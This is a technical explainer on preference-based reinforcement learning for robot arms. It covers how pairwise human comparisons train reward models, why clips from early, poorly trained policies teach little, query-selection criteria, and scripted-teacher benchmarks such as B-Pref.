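# How early policy quality affects human preference feedback in robot learning

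## How a robot learns from pairwise comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. Software turns these choices into a numerical score, and the robot learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, which uses deep neural networks both to control the robot and to compute the score.

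Opening a drawer is a standard task in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that much of this research uses. Before the robot arm has had any training, a person compares two clips of it, each a second or two long. In the left clip, the arm swings up and off to the side. In the right one, it dips, jerks and drifts back. The gripper doesn't touch the handle in either clip, and the drawer stays shut. The person can guess which clip is better, call it a tie or decline to answer, but the robot learns very little about opening drawers from any of these responses.

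### Why ask for comparisons at all

Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward function, a formula that scores how well the robot is doing at every moment. These formulas are hard to write. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use the example of opening a door. The simplest formula gives a reward only once the door is open, so a robot that has never opened one gets no signal that it is getting closer. A more detailed formula must combine the angle of the door, the distance to the handle and any other relevant quantities into a single number, and the robot can then learn behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer intended. Outside the simulator, someone also has to measure these quantities. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, mention accelerometers for detecting that a door has opened and thermal cameras for detecting that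 a robot is pouring. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, still call reward design a central bottleneck.

The other obvious approach is to have the robot imitate a demonstration, which works when somebody can give one. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), who work with four-legged robots, point out in *DAPPER* that the demonstrator must be good with the robot's controls and know beforehand what gait she wants, which rules out most people. Christiano and colleagues had the same worry about any robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one.

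A person comparing two behaviours only has to recognise the better one. She doesn't have to produce it herself or give it a numerical score, and people score less consistently than they compare.

### The loop

The method runs in a cycle. With the drawer as the task, one turn goes like this:

1. The policy acts. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that takes in what the robot observes and puts out its next action. It drives the arm for a while and the computer stores what happened. At the start the network's weights are random and the movements are aimless.
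2. Software cuts the recordings into segments and pairs them up. A segment is a short run of consecutive observations and actions. For their simulated robots Christiano and colleagues used segments of 1.5 seconds, which came to between 15 and 60 time steps depending on the task. A pair of segments, put to a person with the question of which is better, is a preference query.
3. A labeller answers. She picks the left clip or the right one, or marks a tie, or says she can't tell. The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed.
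4. Software fits the reward model to the answers. The reward model is a second neural network. It takes one moment of behaviour and puts out a number, and training adjusts it until the clips that people preferred add up to more than the clips they passed over.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the learned score in place of a hand-written formula. The aim is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards over a segment or over a whole attempt at the task (many algorithms give later rewards a little less weight).
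6. The changed policy drives the arm again, and the next queries come from its new behaviour.

The robot does most of its practice in step 5, with no person watching. This makes the method practical, because Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings.

Implementations differ in their timing. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and fitting the reward model in parallel, passing data between them. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues paused each time the robot had taken a set number of steps, asked a fixed number of queries, and refit the reward model. They then rescored all the robot's past experience with the new model so that the old experience stayed usable.

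Methods also differ in how they pick pairs. The simplest way is to draw them at random. A common alternative is to train several reward models at once and choose the pairs on which their predictions disagree most.

Returning to step 2 matters because the reward model learns from the behaviour in its clips, and a policy that improves soon behaves differently. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the real goal, and the policy trained on it developed some bizarre behaviour.

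### From answers to a reward

Step 4 needs a rule that connects a person's choice between two clips to numbers attached to single moments. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments. At time step $t$ of segment $i$ the robot is in state $s_t^i$ and takes action $a_t^i$, and the reward model $\hat r$ gives that moment the score $\hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$. The predicted return of the segment is the sum

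$$\hat R^i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i).$$

The model then assumes that a labeller prefers segment 1 (written $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$) with probability

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp(\hat R^1)}{\exp(\hat R^1) + \exp(\hat R^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(\hat R^1 - \hat R^2)\big)}.$$

Here $\exp$ is the exponential function. The right-hand form is the logistic curve, and it depends only on the difference between the two returns. The predicted probability that the option with the higher return is preferred is 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3, while a difference of 0 gives 50%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

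Since only differences in reward count, the answers can't determine its absolute level. If the clips are the same length, adding the same constant to the reward at every moment doesn't change any prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on it.

To fit $\hat r$, the computer minimises the cross-entropy loss

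$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]\Big].$$

The set $\mathcal{D}$ holds every query answered so far, each with its two segments and a label $\mu$. The label is a pair of numbers that add up to 1, where $\mu(1)$ is the weight on segment 1 and $\mu(2)$ is the weight on segment 2. If the labeller chose segment 1, then $\mu = (1, 0)$, and the query contributes $-\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]$ to the loss. If the reward model had given that choice a probability of 73%, the contribution is 0.31. If the labeller had instead chosen segment 2, which the model gave a probability of only 27%, the contribution would have been 1.31, and the fit would change the scores much more.

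This model of how people choose is simple, and researchers have modified it in several ways. The formula implies that mistakes vanish when one clip is far better than the other, but real labellers sometimes hit the wrong key however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that any given answer is random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these algorithms, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) simulate a labeller by multiplying the returns by a "rationality constant" $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the simulated labeller chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the higher return more reliably. The sum over the clip may also not be the right quantity to compare. *SP3O* (2026) cites evidence that people also weigh how good a position the robot is in when the clip ends, which the sum leaves out. This is easy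 to believe for the drawer, since a clip that ends with the gripper around the handle looks promising even if nothing has moved yet.

### Ties and skipped queries

A labeller who can't choose between two clips may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them, and the usual practice is to record these cases differently. If she finds the clips equally good, the label is $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$. The loss for that query is then lowest when the two predicted returns are equal, so the reward model learns that the clips are worth the same. If she says that she can't compare them, the query never enters $\mathcal{D}$ and the reward model learns nothing from it. Christiano and colleagues set up this convention, and B-Pref follows it. A skipped query still takes the labeller's time. If unanswered queries are counted, it also uses up part of the feedback budget, which is the number of queries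 that a training run allows.

Other papers handle equal and incomparable pairs differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *SENIOR* (2025) keeps incomparable pairs and labels them $(0.5, 0.5)$. This treats "I can't tell" as "these are equal", so many such answers from early training would push the reward model towards scoring all that behaviour alike. Kadokawa and colleagues use one middle label for both cases. They leave those queries out of the reward loss but use them to train a separate network that predicts whether a person can tell two behaviours apart.

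### Where the policy's quality comes in

The policy being trained produces the behavior that people compare, whereas the photographs people label for an image classifier don't depend on how good the classifier is. The first comparisons therefore show the policy at its worst. A run that starts from scratch can't postpone them, because until someone answers, the reward model's scores are arbitrary and the policy has no meaningful reward to train on.

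Researchers' query schedules give the early period even more weight. In their simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues drew 25% of all comparisons from an untrained policy with random weights, which is 175 comparisons in a run with 700 queries. They then reduced the query rate, reaching half its initial value by the two-millionth frame. This schedule was sensible because the policy needs a decent reward model from the outset, but it means that people do a large share of their work when there is least to see. For one task, balancing a pendulum, Christiano and colleagues told labellers to expect many ties, with the pendulum already down, and many clips that they couldn't judge because it was out of view.

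An untrained policy reaches few of the situations that the robot could be in, and its actions there look incoherent to a labeller. Lee and colleagues conclude in PEBBLE that its queries are "quite limited and likely difficult for human teachers to judge", and the B-Pref paper adds that such queries lack diversity, so a teacher can't convey much through them. Some of this persists after the random phase. Kadokawa and colleagues describe what they call policy bias, in which each new version of the policy is a small update of the previous one, so its clips resemble the earlier clips and each other.

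In tasks with several stages, the problem occurs more than once. Hejna and Sadigh observe that nobody can say where a robot should put a block until it has learned to pick the block up. With the drawer, a labeller can't express a preference for a smooth pull over a rough one until the arm has found the handle. Torne and colleagues likewise expect people's comments to move from early stages and coarse features of the behaviour to later stages and finer details as the policy becomes more capable.

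This process is circular. Good questions need clips in which the robot does something related to the task. The policy needs a reward that points towards the task to produce such clips, and that reward comes from answers to good questions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a "bootstrapping paradox" in *SPEAR*. Their labeller is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, but the same problem arises when a person compares the clips.

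This argument has exceptions. Some systems never start from nothing. The algorithm of Torne and colleagues begins with recorded behaviour and an initial policy. This can be called a warm start, meaning anything that supplies useful behaviour or knowledge before the first query. Even an arm moving at random will sometimes drift towards the handle. A labelling rule in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) shows why this helps. The rule selects the image in which the object is in a better state. If the object is in the same state in both, the rule selects the image with the gripper closer to the handle.

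By that rule, one of two clips of the untrained arm can be better even when both fail at the task and leave the drawer shut. If one ends with the gripper five centimetres from the handle and the other with the gripper pointing at the ceiling, the first is the right choice, and choosing it rewards reaching for the handle, which is the first thing the arm has to learn. If both grippers end up half a metre away, there is hardly anything to choose between. The quality is about equally low in both cases, but only the first pair differs in a way that a person can see and that matters for the task. Good behaviour can lack such a difference too. Kadokawa and colleagues note that people struggle to rank two equally good motions, just as they do two equally bad ones. An early policy usually has both defects, poor behaviour and too little visible difference between clips, so it takes some care to find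 out which one is causing the problem. If it is poor quality, the robot needs some competence before people are asked to compare its clips. If it is a lack of difference, a better choice of pairs might be enough.

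## Theory: why comparing poor behaviour teaches little

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller's reliability depends only on the difference between two clips' returns, so a labeller is as unreliable when comparing returns of 0.1 and 0.2 as when comparing 50.1 and 50.2. If the formula is right, low quality does not in itself make the labels less reliable. But clips from an early policy can still teach very little. Their returns may be so close that the labels are mostly noise, they may never show what the labeller cares about, and they won't show the later stages of a task until the robot has learned the earlier ones.

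### Nearly equal returns

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the returns of two segments, and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the logistic function (without a superscript, $\sigma$ means this function, not a segment). The labeller picks the segment with the higher return 52.5% of the time if $\Delta = 0.1$, which is barely better than chance, and 88% of the time if $\Delta = 2$.

Suppose that many people judge the same pair independently and the majority decides. Each of them is right with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the expected number of right answers has to lie about 1.645 standard deviations above half the total, which gives

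$$n \approx 1.645^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{(p - \tfrac12)^2}.$$

A gap of 0.1 takes about 1,080 answers, but three are enough for a gap of 2, since the majority of three is right 96% of the time.

For small gaps the formula simplifies to roughly $10.8/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed. A better way of counting votes wouldn't change this scaling. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a lower bound that holds for any procedure and also grows as $1/\Delta^2$. The bound is loose, at about 324 answers for a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error.

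In practice, a reward model is trained on answers about many different pairs, but near-ties add very little information. They also sometimes lead people to abstain (skip the question or answer "can't decide"), and labelling experiments have measured how often this happens.

Answers can also split almost evenly because the difference between the options is hidden from the labeller. Xing distinguishes these comparisons from ones that are hard because the options are close in value. In his model, the log-odds of choosing one option are $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, $\beta$ is how much of that difference the labeller takes in, and $\eta$ is a habit such as favouring the clip on the left. With $\eta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 2 gives the same 52.5% chance of choosing the better option as a gap of 0.1 seen with full attention ($\beta = 1$). If $\beta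 = 0$, the answers are coin flips and carry no information, however large the gap.

In the drawer task, raters could split evenly between two clips if one gripper stops just short of the handle and the camera looks straight along the arm, so that nobody can judge the distance. A standard reward model trained on that split would assign the two clips nearly the same reward. A second camera would help in this case, but if the clips really are close in quality, raters need a different pair to compare.

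We can't distinguish the two cases from the answers alone, because the answers depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$. Response times might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. The most sensitive participant was about six times as sensitive to a given difference as the least sensitive. Bars are much simpler than robot videos, so these figures only hint at what we could learn by recording response times in labelling software.

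### What the clips never show

More answers eventually overcome noise. They can't make up for something that no clip contains.

This is easiest to see in a simple reward model. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, assume that the return of a segment is a weighted sum $w \cdot \varphi$, where $\varphi$ lists measurable features of the segment, such as how far the drawer moved, and $w$ lists how much each feature matters to the person. The robot knows the features and has to work out the weights.

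Fisher information is the standard measure of how much an observation narrows down unknown parameters. The more of it a set of answers holds, the smaller the uncertainty that remains about the weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write it out for a linear Bradley–Terry model. One answer contributes

$$\mathcal{I} = \sigma(\Delta)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\varphi^\top, \qquad \Delta = w \cdot \Delta\varphi,$$

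where $\Delta\varphi$ is the difference between the two segments' features. The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of the answer. The matrix $\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\varphi^\top$ records which features differed, and by how much.

Take two features for the drawer task: how close the gripper came to the handle, and how far the drawer opened. The untrained arm never moves the drawer, so any two of its clips differ by some amount $d$ in the first feature and by zero in the second. Then

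$$\Delta\varphi = \begin{pmatrix} d \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{I} = \sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\begin{pmatrix} d^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The information from many answers is the sum of such matrices, and the sum has the same zeros. A million answers would give a precise estimate of the weight on reaching for the handle but no information about the weight on opening the drawer, which is the goal of the task.

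*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves the same point. The error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of comparisons $n$, but only along directions in which the compared features differed. Along any other direction, the error can be as large as the allowed range of weights permits. The paper also constructs a problem with four possible actions in which the action the fitted reward ranks highest earns, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best action, however many comparisons one collects.

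Their remedy is pessimism, which means giving a low value to anything the data hardly cover. This works if the data cover what a good policy does, but it would work poorly for a robot that has never opened the drawer, because the data don't cover opening it. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for pairs with feature differences that past comparisons cover poorly. This is closer to what an early policy needs, but it still requires a clip in which the drawer moves.

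Coverage depends on how the compared behaviours differ, not on how good they are. In another of their examples, two actions have the features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Both score 1 on the first feature, so it cancels and the comparison reveals only the second weight. Similarly, if an expert opened the drawer fully in every clip, comparing those clips would reveal nothing about how much the labeller values an open drawer. Comparing a clip of the drawer open with one of it shut would reveal something about that value.

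A neural network doesn't have a fixed list of features, and it will output a score for an open drawer even if it has never seen one. It extrapolates that score from other behaviour, and no person's answer supports it.

Knowledge from other sources can help when comparisons of poor behaviour teach little. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses older preference data to form an initial belief about the reward before the robot asks any questions. How much this helps depends on the amount of older data and the competence of whoever labelled it. Demonstrations are another source. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing queries by the information they should yield gives at least as much information as the reverse order. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected,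 and a robot that already has one can ask better questions.

### Tasks with several stages

A clip may show something new by chance and so improve coverage, but this becomes less likely with each further stage of a task. Suppose an untrained arm grasps a drawer handle in one attempt out of 100, and pulls in the right direction in one out of 100 of those. It then opens the drawer in one attempt out of 10,000. Correct pulls appear often enough to ask about only after training on comparisons about reaching and grasping has made grasps common.

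Hejna and Sadigh described this problem with the example of the block that the robot must first learn to pick up. Once the robot has learned all it can about the first stage, more questions in the first round don't help it reach the second. The policy has to improve between rounds, so if many questions are asked at the start, some are wasted.

Once the recordings contain several stages, the two clips in a pair may come from different stages. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person can't sensibly weigh an efficient approach to an object against a precise grasp. They asked people to compare 20-step clips of an expert policy opening a window, and the labellers clearly favoured clips from later in the task. Such preferences mostly reflect which stage a clip came from, so they give little information about which action to take within a stage.

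Luan and colleagues use a simplified model with $N$ stages and $A$ possible actions in each to estimate how many more queries it takes to pair clips across all stages than within a stage. In the worst case, the increase is up to the order of $NA\log(NA)$. It rises to $N^2A\log A$ if the stage alone decides every comparison between stages.

The case against comparing clips from different stages may not carry over to an early policy. In the simplified model, the robot moves from each stage to the next whatever it does, so learning that later stages are better can't help it choose an action. But a barely trained arm may never reach the second stage. If a labeller prefers a clip in which the arm is holding the handle to one in which it waves about, her answer rewards reaching that stage, which is what the arm has to learn. The case against these comparisons is stronger once the policy passes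 through the stages reliably.

Luan and colleagues point out that stages identified from a poor policy's behaviour may not fit a better policy, which applies directly to early training. Their method therefore measures how easily the current policy gets from one situation to another, groups situations that are easy to move between into one stage, and updates the measure as the policy changes.

### Very obvious pairs

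A larger difference between two clips makes a comparison more informative only up to a point. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the feature difference equals the return difference $\Delta$, and one answer carries Fisher information $\Delta^2\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ about the weight.

| Difference in return | Chance of the right answer | Answers needed for 95% confidence in the order | Information about the weight |
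|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 45 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1 | 0.089 |

An answer gives the most information when the difference is about 2.4, where the labeller is right 92% of the time. One answer at a difference of 2 gives as much information as about 170 answers at 0.1, or nearly five at 6. Very obvious pairs teach little because their answers are predictable. The answer shows which clip is better, but it would have been the same if the weight had been half or twice as large. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either is.

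*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a bound on the error in estimated reward differences. The bound has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ is a probability of preferring one option. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ multiplies the rest of the bound by 4 for an even choice and by about 400 for a pair six units apart in reward.

The table also helps explain the effect of policy quality, which depends on how much returns vary from clip to clip. This variation tends to be greatest somewhere in the middle of training. Suppose a policy opens the drawer in 2% of its attempts. If software pairs whole attempts at random, about 4% of the pairs show one success and one failure. That share rises to 50% when the success rate is 50%, and falls back to about 4% when it is 98%. Partial progress, such as touching the handle, can also separate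 clips, so real tasks won't follow these percentages exactly. But a nearly perfect policy can still produce too few distinguishable pairs (those in which a labeller can tell which clip is closer to what she wants), for much the same reason as a very poor one.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

If most pairs from an early policy are useless, software could look for the few that aren't. A common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs for which the reward model's predicted probability is nearest 50%, so that the robot asks about the preferences it is least able to predict.

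A prediction of 50% can have two causes. The robot may lack information about what the person wants, in which case an answer would help it learn. Or it may have good evidence that the person will find the clips equal, in which case the answer will be random. Kadokawa and colleagues similarly object that selection methods like this one don't explicitly consider how hard the labelling is for people.

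Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its passenger likes to merge, given only that the answer is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To split that range in half, the car would ask whether she prefers to merge at 24.9 or 25.1. A perfectly discerning passenger's answer would halve the uncertainty, but a real passenger can't feel the difference between the two speeds.

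They also show that volume removal, a selection method then widely used in robotics, has the same weakness in an extreme form. It scores a query highest when every answer is equally likely. Two copies of the same clip meet that condition, so they receive the highest score even though the answer can't teach the robot anything.

The information-gain criterion separates the two meanings of 50%. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced it in this form under the name BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. For each possible query it computes

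$$H[y] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[y \mid w]\big]$$

and picks the query with the highest value. Here $y$ is the answer and $w$ the unknown weights. $H$ is Shannon's entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) writes it out for a choice between two options, one of which has probability $p$:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

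Uncertainty about the answer is measured in bits, from 0 for a certain choice to 1 for an even one. The first term of the criterion is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if her weights were known exactly, averaged over the robot's current estimate of them. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the number of bits the robot can expect to learn.

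Suppose that the robot is torn between two theories of its user. On theory 1 she cares most about speed, and on theory 2 she cares most about smoothness. Here are three pairs it could show her, with the probability that she prefers the left clip:

| Pair | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Robot's prediction | $H[y]$ | $\mathbb{E}[H[y \mid w]]$ | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips of aimless drifting | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
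| A fast, rough pull and a slow, smooth one | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| A drawer pulled open and one left shut | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the first two pairs equally, since the robot predicts 50% for both. The information-gain criterion assigns zero value to the aimless clips and selects the fast and slow pulls. It also rules out the third pair, because both theories predict the same answer. Bıyık and colleagues argue that choosing queries this way also produces questions that people find easy. User studies have tested this claim.

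Calculating information gain requires a probability distribution over reward models. This is manageable for a model with a handful of weights but takes a lot of computation for a neural network, so most systems with neural reward models use disagreement between several networks instead. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply information gain to neural networks by tracking uncertainty in a small number of combined parameters rather than all of them. They also point out that one answer never carries more than one bit of information, however well the software chooses the question.

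Early in training, the second term of the criterion may be unreliable because it depends on the robot's model of what the person can tell apart, and a reward model fitted to a few answers may be badly wrong about that. The choice is also limited to existing clips, so if they all show aimless drifting, even the best available pair is a bad one. Kadokawa and colleagues point out that methods that pick queries from a fixed set of recordings have to assume that the set already contains good pairs.

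In that situation it may be best to ask nothing. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's expected information, for example for the time it takes to answer, and prove that under this criterion the robot should stop asking when the penalty exceeds the expected information for every query. They intended this as a stopping rule, but it could equally be used to decide when to start asking if the policy is still changing.

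### What the calculations assume

All the numbers above rely on the logistic formula being exactly right, which means that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in return. If people pay more attention to some pairs than to others, the fitted reward can be wrong even with unlimited data. In Xing's example, behaviours A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Slight majorities prefer A to B and A to C, while the log-odds for B over C are five times as large as for either of those pairs because the difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward ranks B above A. Other researchers doubt that people compare returns at all and model their choices by regret, meaning how far a behaviour departs from the best available.

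The calculations also assume that the labeller's preferences are fixed, known to her and correct. Agnihotri and colleagues distinguish indecision, which makes a labeller's answers scatter around her own preferences, from misunderstanding, where those preferences differ from the true reward. Asking her more questions averages out the scatter but does not correct the misunderstanding. Her preferences may also shift as she watches the robot improve, in which case her answers from early training no longer fully reflect them.

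Last, the formula assumes that answers are independent. One person judging the same pair 1,080 times would remember her earlier answers, and 1,080 people looking through the same bad camera would make the same mistake. Both cases would require more answers than the formula gives, and possibly no number would be enough.

### What failures can teach

A good counterargument is that failures show the robot what to avoid, and the Fisher information supports it. An untrained arm hits the table in some clips and not in others, so the collision entry of $\Delta\varphi$ is often nonzero, and people's answers reveal how much they mind collisions. A competent arm never hits the table, so comparing its clips teaches the reward model nothing about collisions. Some methods also use low-quality recordings as negative examples without asking for human feedback.

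Comparing failures can teach a robot what to avoid if the failures differ in a way that matters to people, but two clips of aimless drifting don't. The robot also needs to learn what to do, because an arm that stays still avoids every collision but never opens the drawer. Early clips can still become useful if the software keeps them and later pairs them with the first clips in which the drawer moves, since those pairs have the contrast that the early comparisons lacked.

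## Simulation experiments with scripted teachers

Most published scores in this field come from runs in which a program, called a scripted teacher, answers the queries instead of a person. Simulated tasks come with a reward function that their designers wrote. The learning algorithm has no access to this function, but the scripted teacher uses it to add up the true return of each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. Its answers are immediate and free, and researchers can use the same function to measure the robot's final performance. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors.

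### What a perfect teacher hides

An untrained arm might end one clip with its gripper 50 centimetres from the drawer handle and another with its gripper 49.9 centimetres away. The reward functions in these experiments are usually dense, meaning that they reward partial progress, so the second clip has a slightly higher return. A perfect scripted teacher always prefers the second clip, and gives it the same label as if it showed an open drawer and the first clip showed a shut one.

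By the earlier calculation, people would need to give about 1,080 answers to identify the higher return when the gap is 0.1, but the perfect teacher needs to give only one. It also reads positions directly from the simulator, so a bad camera angle doesn't affect it, and it never needs to skip a question.

A scripted teacher that makes no errors removes label noise, but clips from a poor early policy still don't show a drawer opening. If a better starting policy improves the final score with such a teacher, the improvement must come from what the clips contain or from something else that changed along with them. It can't come from making the questions easier to answer, because the teacher already answers them all correctly.

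A scripted teacher can also rank two failures differently than people would. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Cheetah-run, a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run forward. In one clip the cheetah stands still, and in the other it reclines while moving forward a little. People would typically not choose the reclining clip, but the scripted teacher does because its reward function counts only forward speed.

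### Teachers with built-in flaws

The B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues is the standard attempt to make scripted teachers less perfect. Write $R^i$ for the true return of segment $i$, $r_t^i$ for the true reward at step $t$, and $H$ for the number of steps in a segment. The program handles a query in four steps:

1. If $\max(R^1, R^2) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$, both segments are poor and the teacher skips the query.
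2. Otherwise, if $|R^1 - R^2| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$, it answers "equal", with the label $(0.5, 0.5)$.
3. Otherwise it chooses segment 1 with probability
$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^1\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^1\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^2\big)}.$$
4. It flips that choice with probability $\epsilon$.

The perfect teacher has an infinite $\beta$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and both thresholds at zero. Each flawed teacher changes one of these settings:

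| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | Errs more often the closer the two returns are |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair |
| Skipping | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Declines when both clips are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Calls a tie when the returns are close |

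For the short-sighted teacher, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the total weight.

The skipping and equal teachers look like the right tools for studying an early policy, but the way B-Pref sets their thresholds undoes much of this. Reward scales differ from task to task, so a fixed threshold would mean different things in different tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore tie both thresholds to the policy's current performance:

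$$\delta = 0.1 \cdot \frac{H}{T} \cdot R_{\text{avg}}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of a whole attempt and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return per attempt. The threshold is thus 10% of the policy's average return over the length of a clip.

Suppose that an attempt lasts 1,000 steps and a clip lasts 50. A poor policy with an average return of 20 earns about 1 per clip, so the equal teacher's threshold for a tie is 0.1. A good policy with an average return of 900 earns 45 per clip, so the threshold is 4.5. The equal teacher therefore ranks two of the poor policy's clips that differ by 0.2 but calls a tie between two of the good policy's clips that differ by 4. People don't get better at seeing small differences when the robot performs badly. The skipping teacher also compares clips with the policy's own average, so it accepts a typical clip from an untrained policy and skips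 only pairs that are poor for that policy. Later work has kept this convention. For example, *RIME* (2024) uses the same equal teacher with the same factor of 0.1.

The stochastic teacher better reflects the difficulty people have, since it would judge the poor policy's pair correctly only 55% of the time and the good policy's pair 98% of the time. But its error rate depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the teacher ten times as sensitive, even though the clips are the same.

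Lee and colleagues tested the teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. The algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal teachers but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones, so wrong answers did more damage than missing ones. On the harder walking task, Quadruped-walk, the skipping and equal teachers led to better results than the perfect teacher. A likely reason is that the perfect teacher's labels record only which clip is better, not by how much. The loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the predicted gap between two clips, so a correct label for a trivial difference can make the model exaggerate that difference.

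Ties weren't a reliable sign of wasted questions, though. On the same task with 2,000 queries, picking the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about led to more "equal" answers than picking at random, but also to higher final returns.

B-Pref also directly tests when to ask for feedback. With the total number of queries fixed, Lee and colleagues compared an even schedule with one that doubled the first batch and one that halved it. Neither alternative made much difference in most tasks. If early queries were nearly useless, moving them later should have helped. But the teacher was perfect, and the policy had already gone through an exploration stage before the first query, so we can't infer from this result whether sparing a person the early clips would be worthwhile.

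### Exploring before the first question

That exploration stage comes from PEBBLE, which most later methods build on. Before anyone answers a query, the policy trains on a reward for visiting unfamiliar situations:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert.$$

The state $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the states the robot has visited. The reward is high when this neighbour is far away, because the robot has then rarely been near $s_t$. Maximising this reward spreads out the visited states, which raises their entropy. In B-Pref the stage lasts 10,000 steps for PEBBLE, and several later papers use 9,000. Either is about 1% of a million-step run.

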